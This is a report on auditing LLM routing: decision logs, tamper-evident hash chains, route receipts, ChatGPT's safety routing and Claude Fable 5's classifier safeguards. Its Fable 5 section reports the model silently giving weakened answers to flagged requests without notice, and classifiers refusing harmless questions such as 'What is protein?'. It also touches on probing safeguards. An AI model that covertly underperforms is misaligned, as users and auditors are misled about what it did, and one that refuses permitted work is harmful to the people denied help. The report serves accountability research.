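If the retailer had stored only a hash of claim 4417, it could confirm which message the classifier received if someone produced a copy. The customer might still have hers, but the retailer would have to repeat any trimming exactly for the hashes to match. If she had deleted the message, no one could run the classifier on it again, because a hash can't be turned back into text. Hashing also doesn't fully protect her privacy, because anyone who can guess a short, common message can hash the guess and see whether it matches.

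A redacted summary can destroy evidence that a routing audit needs. An English summary of claim 4417 would lose the claim's original language and length, the two features under suspicion. The retailer would do better to keep the exact input in a restricted store and put its hash and a link in the decision log. After deleting the message, the retailer can leave the log unchanged but can no longer replay the decision.

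Storage costs are manageable for short records. A service that makes 5 million routing decisions a day and stores 3 KB for each will add 15 GB a day, or about 5.5 TB a year. If it also stored a 30 KB conversation with every decision, the total would be 165 GB a day. Most of that would be repetition where several decisions concern the same conversation, so the service could store the conversation once and link each decision to it.

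Many operators save space by keeping only a sample of their traces. A random 1% is enough to estimate how often a router picks the small model, but it would probably not include claim 4417. An operator that has to answer individual complaints needs a record of every decision that could lead to one.

### Showing that nobody changed the record

A complete log is weak evidence if the operator could have edited it after a complaint. Bernstein's log is append-only in how the software writes to it, but an operator can still edit the file by hand. The documentation even suggests doing so to trim a broken last line.

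Ojewale and colleagues make changes detectable with a hash chain. Each entry contains the hash of the entry before it, and its own hash covers both its content and that earlier hash:

- *h*₀ = a fixed starting value
- *h*ₙ = H(*e*ₙ, *h*ₙ₋₁)

Here *e*ₙ is the content of entry *n*, and H is the hash function, SHA-256 in their library. If someone changes the logged score from 0.31 to 0.61, the entry's hash no longer matches its content, and recomputing that hash breaks the link to the next entry. An auditor finds the break by recalculating the chain from the start.

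Someone with full control of the file can get around this by recomputing every later hash as well. Ojewale and colleagues recommend cryptographic signatures or an external timestamping service for stronger protection. They also write that recalculating the chain reveals whether anyone has truncated the log, but this works only if the auditor knows the expected number of entries or the last hash from another source, because the entries left after someone deletes the end of a chain still form a valid chain. A retailer could address both problems by sending the latest hash to an outside party every hour.

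A hash chain protects whatever the software wrote, including its errors. If a bug makes the router log "fallback: no" for every request, the chain will preserve the false entries. If the software never logs a decision, the chain will have no gap to reveal the omission. To find such errors, an auditor has to compare the log with independent records, such as the provider's bills or the traces of the model calls.

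### Recording who approved the settings

A decision record also leaves out the design reason, such as why the retailer set the limit for automatic rulings at 100 euros. Ojewale and colleagues address this by putting human decisions in the same log as technical events. They define three kinds of entry:

- an approval, such as permission to deploy a model or extend it to more users
- a risk waiver, which permits a departure from the usual controls for a limited time or scope
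- an attestation, a statement that, for example, an evaluation is complete

Each entry names the person responsible and records their rationale or statement, what it applies to, any conditions, and supporting documents. Staff can enter these through a command-line tool that prompts for each item. The design also allows stricter rules for high-risk systems, such as requiring approval before any deployment.

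For the retailer, an approval might record that the head of customer service accepted the 100-euro limit because reviewing smaller claims cost more than it saved. A waiver might show that someone allowed the classifier to be used before anyone had tested it in Polish. The configuration version in the decision record would link claim 4417 to both entries. People can leave their real motives out of such entries. But if an entry's date is reliable and earlier than the deployment, the auditor knows that nobody invented the reason after the complaint.

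Most of the paper's design covers a model's life cycle, from training to deployment and incidents. Its common fields include identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment, but it has no dedicated field for a candidate set or routing score, so these would have to go in a free-form "details" field. Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge that systems with several components need matching formats and a way to connect events across them. Their library shows that the design can work in software, but they leave the question of how developers and auditors use such logs in practice to future research.

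They also state that audit trails provide traceability "but not causal explanation". In one of their scenarios, a bank's chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage to a customer. The bank can use the trail to look up which version was running, what its settings were and who approved it. But it still has to analyse its logs and interview its staff to learn why the customer received that advice.

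## Auditing a router that a provider runs

The retailer could log the score and threshold for Decision 2 because it ran the classifier itself. When a company instead buys routing as part of a model service, it sends each request under one model name, and the provider's software picks the exact version, the type of capacity and sometimes the model. Any scores and candidate sets stay on the provider's machines, so the customer sees only what the provider includes in its responses, dashboards and documentation.

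Providers differ in how much they disclose. Schmalbach notes that Amazon's Bedrock router predicts how well each model in a family would answer a prompt, weighs quality against cost, and returns the name of the model it chose. Google's "latest" model names are aliases for the newest release of a model, so a customer who sends the same prompt under the same name on two days can reach two different models if Google swaps in a new release in between.

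### A receipt for each answer

In May 2026 Schmalbach proposed that providers issue a "route receipt", a short record of the path a request took, in a format that customers could store, export or show to someone else. Every receipt would have ten fields:

- the version of the receipt format, an identifier for the receipt and another for the request
- the time
- whether the model name was fixed, a moving alias or the name of a router
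- whether a fallback occurred
- whether a safety system intervened
- the type of region that processed the request
- whether the answer was complete
- a list of anything the provider redacted

A receipt's optional fields cover the model requested, the model that answered, the service tier, the tools used, any cut to the input, and the chain of providers. Because both model names are optional, a provider could issue a valid receipt that names neither. A customer negotiating for receipts should insist on both names.

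Schmalbach gives the example of a fictional legal-technology company, Northstar, whose software leaves an important exception out of a contract summary. The receipt shows that no fallback occurred and that the request kept its priority tier, so the engineers can stop investigating both. It also shows that the moving alias pointed to a model version dated 18 April, while Northstar had tested one dated 2 March. The engineers still have to run the older version on the same contract to find out whether the update caused the omission.

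The receipt deliberately records facts about the route and leaves out explanations. Schmalbach excludes hidden reasoning, proprietary routing logic, details that would help people bypass safety systems, and the layout of the provider's infrastructure. A receipt could attribute a fallback to a rate limit without giving the limit. This suits capacity fallbacks, where the event itself explains the fallback, but it is much less useful when a classifier made the choice.

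Suppose a provider had made Decision 2 for claim 4417 and issued a receipt naming the small model and showing no fallback. The receipt would rule out one of the nine explanations the retailer considered for that choice: that the router picked the large model but it was unavailable. The optional field for cut-off input might help check another. The standard fields don't include the candidate set, the threshold, the router's version or a random test, although a provider could add them as extensions.

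Schmalbach read the public documentation of eight platforms on 29 April 2026 to find out how much of a receipt they already provide. He found parts of one on all eight, but none offered a portable record of the full route for each answer.

| Platform | What customers or operators could see | What he did not find |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | Service tier, web searches, citations | The model behind an alias, a broad fallback record |
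| Anthropic API | Service tier, web searches, citations | The exact model version, the full fallback path |
| Amazon Bedrock | Service tier, the model its router chose | The region for each request, a trace of tool searches |
| Google Vertex AI and Gemini | Types of model name, routing settings | The route that served a request |
| Microsoft Foundry | Router modes, notices about model versions | A route record for each answer |
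| OpenRouter | Routing settings, the model used after a fallback | A unified record, a trace of tool searches |
| vLLM and SGLang, software for running models on one's own servers | Settings, with logs or performance data | A portable record for each answer |

Schmalbach's position paper reports no live measurements, so it doesn't show how often aliases change, how often providers fall back to another model, or whether receipts would help real investigators. A gap in its table means that he found no suitable field in the documentation, but the provider may still hold the information internally. He suggests two follow-up studies. In one, researchers would send fixed prompts to moving aliases over a set period and log every change in the reported model. In the other, they would deliberately cause errors, where a provider's terms allow it, and check whether the resulting fallback is visible.

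### ChatGPT's safety routing

OpenAI launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025 with a router that automatically sent queries to different models. Within a week or so of the announcement, Goldman (2025) reported on the reaction in *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, though she also suggested that routing might be the future of AI.

The following month, OpenAI added routing for safety. On 2 September, it announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that it would send sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Later that month, in response to users' complaints, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that OpenAI was testing a system that could switch models mid-chat when the conversation turned to "sensitive and emotional topics" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). The system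 decided message by message, and each switch was temporary. Users could ask ChatGPT which model was active.

This kind of disclosure is weak evidence for an audit. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that the switch became obvious only to users who asked, and a user has to suspect a switch before asking. The router also routed each message separately, so it may have sent the user's question to a different model from the one that wrote the suspect reply. A truthful answer about the active model could then be wrong about the earlier reply. A label stored with each reply would avoid both problems.

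OpenAI said it switched models to handle distress with more care, but it was vague about what triggered a switch. Its September announcement concerned people in acute distress, while Turley's statement covered emotional topics in general. heise's *ChatGPT changes model for sensitive topics* pointed out that it wasn't clear how sensitive a topic had to be. A user who learned that ChatGPT had moved her message to another model still couldn't tell whether the message met OpenAI's criteria.

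The system has changed several times since. In October, OpenAI (2025) described sending sensitive parts of conversations to GPT-5 Instant, a faster model, when the user had selected automatic routing or a non-reasoning model. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*, which cites WIRED, OpenAI later removed the general router for free users and those on the $5 subscription, and made GPT-5.2 Instant their default. Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026) reported that GPT-4o and the original GPT-5 models would be unavailable in ChatGPT from 13 February.

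OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) announced further safety updates meant to help ChatGPT notice risk that emerges gradually. It remains unclear whether OpenAI still switches models for individual messages. If it does, it can't be using the arrangement it described in October 2025, because GPT-5 Instant is no longer available in ChatGPT. For the same reason, someone investigating a conversation from that autumn can't repeat it in ChatGPT with the same models.

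### What Claude Fable 5 did with flagged requests

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with classifiers to detect several kinds of restricted request. News reports since then have not clearly distinguished requests that Anthropic visibly passed to another model from requests that it silently altered. The best evidence is the original system card, Anthropic's published account of the model's tests and safeguards. Anthropic has rewritten the relevant passage, but Willison (2026) quoted the original the day after the release in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*.

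The original card put three kinds of request in the visible group: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts at distillation (using one model's output to train another). The silent group consisted only of requests about developing frontier language models, such as designing specialised chips or building systems to train a model across many machines. For these, Anthropic wrote that "Fable 5 will not fall back to a different model." Instead, Anthropic would make Fable 5 less effective by modifying the prompt, using steering vectors (numbers added to a model's internal calculations to push its behaviour in some direction) or fine-tuning a small part of the model.

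| Requests that a classifier flagged | At launch | After the change in June |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, distillation | Visible fallback to Opus 4.8 | Visible fallback to Opus 4.8 |
| Frontier language-model development | Fable 5 answered in a weakened form, without a notice | Visible fallback to Opus 4.8 |

The table describes Anthropic's own apps. Fortune (2026) wrote that someone using Fable 5 to build an AI "would default to a less capable model". That is true of the revised system, but at launch the system silently made Fable 5 give worse answers instead of switching models.

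The revised *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026) supports this reading. Its changelog for 11 June records that the earlier safeguards were replaced, and a later section notes that the earlier ones modified the model's capabilities while it ran. But the main description of the safeguards now covers only the visible fallback. An auditor who read only that description would be wrong about the safeguards in place at launch, so dated copies of a provider's documentation are worth keeping.

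Anthropic estimated that the silent measures would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. A log of model names would have been misleading for those customers, because it would have shown only that they requested Fable 5 and Fable 5 answered, with no fallback. A route receipt would have been equally misleading except for its safety field, where an honest provider would have had to enter "intervened". A customer testing Fable 5 on this kind of work could have recorded the weakened answers as the model's normal performance.

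Critics objected especially to the secrecy. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert called a model "categorically misaligned" if it becomes less capable without telling him (Understanding AI, *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*). Anthropic reversed its decision late on 10 June. In a statement reproduced in Willison (2026), *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, it apologised and called the invisible safeguards "the wrong tradeoff". It promised to show users every fallback to Opus 4.8 and to give a reason for each refusal to customers using its API, the interface through which other software calls the model.

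Willison welcomed the notices but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals. A notice lets a customer object to a restriction, but it doesn't show that the restriction is justified. Anthropic has at least published its reason for the restriction. It worries about helping other developers build powerful systems without adequate safeguards, though it says it is still uncertain how severe the risk is.

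By late November 2026, the newest Fable model was Fable 5.2. According to *Claude Fable 5.2*, most of Anthropic's apps send requests flagged for cybersecurity to Opus 4.8 and those flagged for biology to Opus 5. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, a help page for the two earlier versions, states that the user sees a notice when the model switches and that each response from a fallback model is labeled with that model's name. API customers have to set up fallback themselves. Otherwise, the classifier blocks the request and they receive a refusal.

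### What a reason code adds

Anthropic's refusals now carry a reason code, a short label for the policy area involved. The 16 June version of Anthropic's developer page *Refusals and fallback* listed `cyber`, `bio`, `frontier_llm` and `reasoning_extraction`, the last for attempts to get the model to reproduce its internal reasoning. At that point, the record of a fallback included the names of the two models but not the reason code. The November version adds the code to that record and a fifth code, `general_harms`, to the list.

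For an auditor, this is more useful than a model name alone. Anthropic's automatic fallback responds only to a safety classifier, not to rate limits or overload, so an auditor who sees a fallback in the record can rule out a capacity problem. Customers can also use the code to work out which policy to read and which kind of mistake to complain about. The record only partly fills the gap that Schmalbach found in April, because it covers safety fallbacks but not other routing changes.

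The code doesn't show which part of the request triggered the classifier. Suppose the retailer uses Fable 5 for warranty claims, and a customer attaches the safety sheet for a garden pesticide. The request comes back with the code `bio`. Anthropic's classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so the cause could be the customer's message, the attachment or a product description that the retailer's software added. The retailer would need a different remedy in each case.

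Refusals can also come with a sentence of explanation, but it may only restate the rule that was applied. In an example from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, the code is `cyber` and the explanation attributes the refusal to restrictions on "violative cyber content". Some refusals have neither a code nor an explanation because they don't fit any named category. Anthropic describes this as normal and permanent.

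A code also doesn't show whether the classifier was right. When a reporter for Understanding AI asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" on 10 June, the question triggered a downgrade. The next day, the same question got a normal answer. The reporter could see that something had changed, but an outsider can't tell whether Anthropic had retrained the classifier or moved a threshold, and usually can't rerun the earlier version to check.

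Customers can also overlook records they receive. A refusal arrives as a successful response, so a monitoring tool that counts only errors will miss it. After a fallback, Anthropic may send later requests in the same conversation straight to the fallback model for about an hour. Those responses have no fallback marker, because no classifier refused them. To find them, an auditor has to read the list of attempts in the usage data, which shows that only the fallback model ran. Anthropic also bills from this list, so the auditor can compare it with the invoice.

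### Why providers withhold reasons, and what critics propose

In its apology, Anthropic also gave its reasons for keeping the safeguards invisible. People can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, and making it robust takes time. An invisible one can target requests more narrowly, so Anthropic could launch quickly and with very few false positives (harmless requests that a classifier flags by mistake).

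The concern about probing is reasonable, since a person testing the limits can learn from each notice whether a classifier caught the attempt. But a provider can make probing more expensive without hiding the notices. Anthropic now charges for some refusals issued before the model writes anything, including those coded `bio` and `frontier_llm`, to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. The disadvantage is that customers also pay when a harmless request is mistakenly refused in one of these categories.

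Some evidence supports the claim about false positives. Anthropic calls its visible safeguards intentionally broad, and the protein question shows how broad they were at launch. Later evidence suggests that visible safeguards can come to produce fewer false positives. In September 2026 Anthropic counted `frontier_llm`, which it had made visible in June, among the categories with few false positives. It also announced an update to the biology classifier that it said substantially reduced false positives. These are the company's own assessments, and a low count of mistakes could partly reflect how few people send such requests. Still, they make it hard to argue that a safeguard must be invisible to be precise.

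Providers may also withhold details to protect trade secrets, since a competitor could learn from a router's scoring formula or its ranking of suppliers. Schmalbach accepts this reason and doesn't ask providers to publish the formula or the ranking. He proposes three tiers of disclosure. Users would see simple labels, such as "fallback occurred". Developers and administrators would see what they need for debugging, such as the model that answered and a general reason for any fallback. Auditors would see the most complete record and could review sensitive safety details in a controlled environment.

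Under his proposal, providers would have to name each field they redact and give one of seven reasons: privacy, security, safety, trade secret, contract, not collected or not applicable. They could also list who may see the field. An auditor could then tell whether a missing score was withheld, and is therefore worth requesting, or was never stored.

Marked redactions work poorly when the provider wants to hide that anything happened. If Anthropic had redacted the safety field only for requests about developing language models, those customers could have inferred from the redaction that a classifier had flagged them. To prevent this, Anthropic would have had to redact the field on every receipt. Customers would then have known that Anthropic might be altering some answers, but not which ones.

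Giving auditors confidential access deals with this better, because they can check flagged requests without the provider disclosing each one publicly. EU law already provides a version of this access for personal data through the review of claimed trade secrets that the Dun & Bradstreet judgment requires. A business customer that wants such access for its own auditor would generally have to negotiate it in the contract.

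The contract should cover tests as well as records. Even the most detailed receipt wouldn't show why a classifier flagged the retailer's warranty claim. The provider could find out by running the classifier on the claim with and without the pesticide sheet, then give the auditor both results without revealing the classifier or its threshold.

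## What routing logs settle and what they leave open

An operator with a complete decision log can settle some questions without knowing why the router made any of its choices. Suppose the retailer has barred a certain model from handling customers' messages. One entry showing that the model handled such a message proves a breach. To prove that no breach occurred, the auditor has to check every entry. A random sample can only limit how common breaches could be. If the barred model appears in none of 1,000 randomly drawn entries, the auditor can be 95% confident that it handled no more than about 3 in every 1,000 requests.

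The log also shows how often fallbacks occurred. If the retailer finds 60 fallbacks in 2,000 requests, its fallback rate is 3%. If 50 of the 60 happened within ten minutes, an outage is a more likely cause than anything in the customers' messages.

Random choices are hard to check one at a time. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) points out that any result a random process could have produced looks valid, however unlikely it was. Suppose the retailer sends a random 5% of low-scoring claims to the large model to compare results, and an employee marks friends' claims as part of this test. No single entry would expose the employee, but the auditor should expect about 100 of 2,000 low-scoring claims to be in the test, and chance would almost never produce 140. If the employee removed a randomly drawn claim for each friend's claim added, the count would stay at about 100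 and the auditor wouldn't notice.

### Testing whether the router's choices changed

Suppose the retailer releases a new version of its software, and the large model's share of requests falls from 42% to 31%. The auditor has 2,000 requests from before the release and 2,000 from after it, so the large model handled 840 and then 620. A standard test compares the fall with the variation that chance alone would produce:

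- share across both periods: (840 + 620) / 4,000 = 0.365
- standard error: √(0.365 × 0.635 × (1/2,000 + 1/2,000)) ≈ 0.0152
- *z* = (0.42 − 0.31) / 0.0152 ≈ 7.2

Auditors commonly treat a *z* above about 2 as evidence of a real change. At 7.2, chance is not a serious explanation.

The test assumes that the requests are independent, which routed requests often aren't. If they came in conversations of ten and the router always treated a whole conversation alike, the auditor would have only 200 independent observations on each side, and *z* would drop to about 2.3. Testing many shares at once also raises the risk of false alarms. An auditor who compares twenty shares at the usual 5% level can expect about one.

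Even a *z* of 7.2 doesn't show what changed. The release may have had nothing to do with it, as in these invented figures:

| Type of claim | Claims before | To the large model | Claims after | To the large model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warranty | 1,100 | 660 (60%) | 550 | 330 (60%) |
| Refund | 900 | 180 (20%) | 1,450 | 290 (20%) |
| Total | 2,000 | 840 (42%) | 2,000 | 620 (31%) |

Here the router treated each type of claim as before, but customers sent fewer warranty claims and more refund claims. An auditor can see this in a log that records each claim's type.

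If the shares within each type had fallen too, the auditor would check the other fields for a new threshold, a missing candidate, more fallbacks or a new classifier, any of which could explain the fall. If the cause was a new classifier that gives lower scores, the log would show the lower scores but not which features of a message lowered them.

### When the rule is written down

With a fixed-rule router, an engineer can work out what caused a decision from the log and the version of the code that made it. The log for Decision 3 records a claim for 38 euros, and the limit in force was 100 euros, so a claim for 101 euros would have gone to a reviewer. The 38-euro claim would still have received an automatic ruling if it had been written in English, because the rule doesn't use the claim's language.

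Checking a logged decision against the routing code works only if the log contains everything the rule used. If a language model extracted the 38 euros from the customer's message, the rule explains how that amount affected the routing, but not how the model arrived at it. If the customer had asked for 380 euros and the model had misread her message, the log and the code would still agree, even though the claim had skipped a review it needed.

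Reviewers can learn much less from the code of a trained classifier, such as the one in Decision 2. Kroll and colleagues note that the code shows the learning method but not the decision rule that emerged from the data.

### Two routers with identical logs

A log's size alone doesn't help an auditor infer a routing rule that nobody has written down. In an invented example, a service has logged 1,000 requests, of which 300 are short and not in English, and 700 are long and in English. Router A sends short messages to the small model, because its designers assumed that short questions take little compute to answer. Router B sends messages that aren't in English there. On these requests, both routers send the same 300 to the small model and the other 700 to the large one.

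The two logs are identical, even though router A follows a cost rule and router B treats people differently based on their language. A single short request in English would distinguish the routers, since A would send it to the small model and B to the large one.

Two more rules fit the same log. Router C uses the small model only for messages that are both short and not in English, and router D uses it for messages that are short, not in English, or both.

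| Kind of request | Number in the log | A: short | B: not English | C: both | D: either |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, not English | 300 | small | small | small | small |
| Long, English | 700 | large | large | large | large |
| Short, English | 0 | small | large | large | small |
| Long, not English | 0 | large | small | large | small |

If the short English request goes to the large model, the auditor can discard A and D but needs a long request in another language to tell B from C.

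The general condition is that the log must contain cases in which the candidate reasons disagree. Let *f*(*x*) be the choice that one candidate reason predicts for request *x*, and *g*(*x*) the choice that another predicts. A log of requests *x*₁ to *x*ₙ can separate the two only if:

- *f*(*x*ᵢ) ≠ *g*(*x*ᵢ) for at least one *i*

A million more requests of the two kinds already in the log wouldn't meet this condition, so an auditor who put the chance of router B at 20% before reading them should leave it there afterwards.

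For claim 4417, which was short and in Polish, the auditor should first search the retailer's log for short English claims and long Polish ones. These claims will give weaker evidence than in the example, because a real classifier's output can depend on far more than two features. For instance, the short English claims might mostly concern phone cases and the long Polish ones shoes.

### What stored scores add

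Some routers score every candidate model and pick the one with the highest score. If the log shows 0.51 for the large model and 0.49 for the small one, the auditor learns that the choice was close. Moslem and Kelleher warn that small prediction errors can flip a choice between nearly tied candidates, so a close score gives auditors good reason to distrust any confident account of why one model won. The scores don't show what drove the choice. Two routers could produce these scores for the same message, one because of the message's length and the other because of its language.

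A long run of stored scores can answer a narrower question, which is whether the request affected the choice at all. Lai, Chen and Ye (2026), in *When LLM Routers Overpay*, split a router's score for model *i* on request *x* into two parts:

- *S*ᵢ(*x*) = *S̄*ᵢ + *r*ᵢ(*x*)

Here *S̄*ᵢ is the model's average score over all requests, and *r*ᵢ(*x*) is the amount by which this request raised or lowered it. Suppose the large model averages 0.56 and the small one 0.48. The request that scored 0.51 for the large model and 0.49 for the small one then lowered the large model's score by 0.05 and raised the small model's by 0.01. Its content favoured the small model, and the large one won only because its average score is higher, so it would be close to the opposite of the truth to say that the router judged this request to need the large model.

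Lai and colleagues found this pattern in several kinds of trained router. When an expensive model and a cheaper one would do equally well, a regression-based router chose the expensive one 97.6% of the time. This rose to 98.6% when the router used only the average scores, and the preference disappeared when it used only the request-specific parts. Two other designs behaved similarly, although routers trained as classifiers showed a much weaker preference. In a separate experiment, adding random errors to the scores made choices unstable but didn't shift them towards the expensive model, which happened only when there was a lasting advantage in the scores.

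### Whether the router chose the model for this request

When operators say that their router chose a model for a particular request, several studies give auditors grounds to ask for evidence. Agrawal and Gupta (2025) write in *LLMRank* that routers designed without regard to cost often send nearly every query to one strong model. They don't measure this, and they present their own router as the remedy, so the claim is weak evidence by itself.

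A small experiment supports it, though the routers favoured a cheap model. Garg and Sagtani (2026), in *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing*, trained three routers to choose among four sizes of Google's Gemma 4 model. The smallest was the correct choice for 79.3% of the training examples, and all three routers learned to pick it almost every time. Accuracy stayed the same when the researchers replaced the descriptions of the queries with random numbers, and when they shuffled the correct answers during training. The explanation for nearly any choice these routers made is that the smallest model was usually right in the training data.

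Message length had the most influence on the routers' scores in this experiment, but a router trained without length features still almost always chose the smallest model. An auditor could therefore find a feature that affects the score and still be wrong to give it as the reason for the choice. Garg and Sagtani trained these routers only on Gemma 4 models. A router trained to give the rarer answers more weight did use all four sizes.

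Larger tests suggest that many routers do react to the request, but only to its general type. *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared ten routing methods using 21 datasets and 33 models. The leading methods performed nearly as well as a simple baseline that sends every query in a dataset to the model that does best on that dataset. Li and colleagues infer that much of the benefit of routing may come from recognising broad categories, such as mathematics or code, rather than from fine judgements about single queries. On queries that at most three of the candidate models could answer, two of the leading routers produced a correct answer less than a quarter of the time.

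*Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided* (Wang, White and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about commercial products. The researchers tested six routers in 14 settings on 800 queries, and none beat a random choice between two well-chosen models at the same average cost. They also measured how closely the strength of the chosen model tracked the difficulty of the query, on a scale from −1 to 1, and no setting exceeded 0.20. Most of the routers sent nearly all the questions from one source to the same model. The researchers work for a company, Fastino Labs, and report that their own router also failed to beat the random choice.

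A router can react strongly to a request and still fail to beat a baseline, because it may be reacting to the wrong feature. Some routers do outperform a strong single model. In Li and colleagues' tests, the best methods were up to 4% more accurate than GPT-5, the best single model, or up to 31.7% cheaper at the same accuracy. The commercial router OpenRouter was 24.7% less accurate than GPT-5, though it drew on a different set of models that the researchers couldn't change. LLMRank scored slightly higher than GPT-4 on its test set at about a third of the cost.

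LLMRank also records readable features of each query. In a published example, the record for a question about bacteria includes the task type "biology multiple choice", a complexity score of 0.40, an estimate of two reasoning steps, and a one-sentence rationale that the question requires knowledge of biology. Most logs contain less than this. However, the network that picks the model combines such features with an embedding of the text, so the record doesn't show which features determined the choice.

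For claim 4417, the retailer can start by calculating what share of that month's refund claims went to the small model. If it was 97%, knowing that the router chose the small model for this claim adds almost nothing to knowing that it usually sends refund claims there. If it was 50%, something about the claim probably affected the choice, and the auditor still has to find out what.

### Whether an audit needs reasons at all

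Researchers disagree about how much an audit needs to explain. Kroll and colleagues argue that publishing a system's code is often neither necessary nor sufficient to show that it is fair. Disclosure can expose private data and help people game the system. A person who has read the rule can also still wonder whether anyone applied it to her. They propose that operators instead prove "procedural regularity", which has four parts:

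- the same rule produced every decision
- the operator fixed and recorded the rule before knowing whom it would affect
- the rule and the inputs are enough to reproduce each decision
- no interested party controls any random input

An operator can prove much of this while keeping the rule secret. It first publishes a cryptographic commitment, which hides the rule but prevents the operator from swapping it later. After a decision, it produces a zero-knowledge proof, which lets an outsider verify that the committed rule gave this result without seeing the rule. Kroll's talk *Accountability in the Governance of Machine Learning* describes audit logs, built from these two tools, whose integrity the public could check.

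With such a proof, the customer behind claim 4417 could be sure that the retailer hadn't lowered her score by hand or moved the threshold after she complained, but she wouldn't learn whether writing in Polish had counted against her. Router B, which sends every non-English message to the small model, could pass all four parts of the test. Kroll and colleagues accept this limit and call it "a separate challenge" to show that a procedure rests on sound reasoning.

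They add that similar methods can prove that a system does not use an attribute such as race. This would be difficult for the retailer because its classifier takes the message itself as input. Removing a field labelled "language" wouldn't hide that the text is in Polish.

Auditors can also examine outcomes, again without asking for reasons. Kroll and colleagues note that discrimination is visible only across many people, so a customer can't detect it by checking her own case. The retailer could have reviewers decide 300 Polish and 300 English refund claims without seeing the system's rulings. If the system had wrongly refused 36 of the Polish claims and 15 of the English ones, the difference would have a *z*-score of about 3.1, which is strong evidence that Polish speakers get worse rulings.

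This result would justify acting immediately on behalf of Polish customers, but it wouldn't show that the router was at fault, because both models might handle Polish badly. The retailer could compare the two models' rulings on Polish claims, but only if the router had sent some of those claims to the large model.

In *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (2018), Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas distinguish rules that people can't follow from rules that people can follow but can't make sense of. Explaining how a model works helps with the first kind, but judging whether a rule is justified also requires knowing how its designers arrived at it. Suppose the retailer established that its classifier gives short messages low scores. The customer would understand the rule but could reasonably ask what message length has to do with a claim's difficulty. To answer her, the retailer would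 need records of how it chose the training data and whether anyone had tested the classifier on short messages about complicated claims.

Kroll's later paper, *Outlining Traceability* (2021), moves in this direction. It holds that an operator must establish how a system worked, and how and why people created it, in a way that explains its behaviour. For claim 4417, that account would include the approval of the 0.50 threshold and the decision to use the classifier before testing it in Polish.

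Such records don't show whether the reasons in them are good. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026) notes that a technical report on managing software versions defines traceability partly as the degree to which each element "establishes its reason for existing". The paper objects that the traced record contains no assessment of those reasons. An auditor who traces the retailer's 100-euro limit to its approval learns who gave the reason and when, but would still have to check whether reviewing smaller claims costs more than it saves.

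Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford, in *Seeing without Knowing* (2018), doubt that looking inside a system is enough to hold anyone accountable. They argue that people may see how it works and still lack the understanding or power to change it, and that an audit should cover the people and institutions around the software. Their argument applies to claim 4417, because the refusal also depended on the retailer's refund policy, how many reviewers it employs and whether anyone reads complaints in Polish. Neither the full routing log nor a perfect explanation of the 0.31 would cover these factors.

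The retailer can reconsider the customer's refund and establish that its process fails Polish speakers without explaining any of the classifier's scores. But to repair the classifier, it has to know what lowers the scores. It would need to add short claims that are hard to decide to the training data if the cause is length, or claims in Polish if the cause is language. If the log has too few short English and long Polish claims to show which is the cause, the retailer will have to write some and run the classifier on them.

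## Re-running the router to test a reason

To find out whether length or language lowered the score of claim 4417, the retailer can run counterfactual tests, in which its classifier scores altered versions of the message. It first has to show that it can reproduce the original choice. An auditor checks this with a replay, running the same router version on the stored input to see whether the router makes the same choice.

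For Decision 2, the choice between the small and the large model, the auditor would work in this order:

1. Restore the router version, configuration, input and candidate set from the log.
2. Replay the claim unchanged and compare the score and choice with the logged ones.
3. Repeat the unchanged replay to measure how often the choice varies by itself.
4. Change one feature, such as the language, and replay the altered claim equally often.
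5. Change features in combination.
6. Report how often each change flipped the choice, next to how often it flipped with no change.

If the unchanged claim scores 0.44 instead of 0.31, the auditor has restored something wrongly or the log contains an error. Any further tests would then be on a different router from the one that handled the claim.

The number of repeats affects how stable a router looks. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) gives the example of a system that returns one answer with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1. The chance that *k* runs all agree is 0.9ᵏ + 0.1ᵏ, which is 73% for three runs but 43% for eight. An operator could therefore report better agreement just by running fewer replays. Even 20 identical replays are consistent with a flip rate of up to about 14%, at 95% confidence.

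The auditor also has to say what the replays agreed on. In one of Khatchadourian's tests, an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4 handled 50 invented data problems three times each. It reached the same decision all three times on 84% of the problems, but called the same tools in the same order on only 26%. On one problem, all three runs ended in "quarantine", but only one included a call to escalate the problem to a person. An auditor who compared only the final decisions would have missed that difference.

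Without the unchanged replays, an auditor can mistake noise for an effect. Gonuguntla (2026, *The Replay Gap*) restarted recorded runs of a coding agent partway through and continued each one with a different model or with the same model as a control. When a larger model took over early from a smaller one, its first action differed from the recorded action in 74% of cases. When the smaller model continued its own run, its first action also differed in 35% of cases, so the change of model accounts for only about 39 of the 74 percentage points.

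### Restoring the conditions

*NovaFabric* (2026) distinguishes two meanings of "replay". An engineer can send the stored input to a live model, which may answer differently, or rebuild the run from the model's stored responses, which gives the same result every time. If an operator says "all our decisions replay correctly", an auditor should ask which kind of replay they mean.

In Decision 1, a language model replied "refund agent". Rebuilding the run from that stored reply checks whether the retailer's software handled the reply properly. It can't test whether the customer's language mattered, because the stored reply stays the same even if the auditor changes the message. *RagHarnessDebugger* (2026) sensibly counts a replay of a changed decision only if the record covers everything the alternative path depends on. If that path needs a model response that nobody recorded, someone has to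 run the model to get it.

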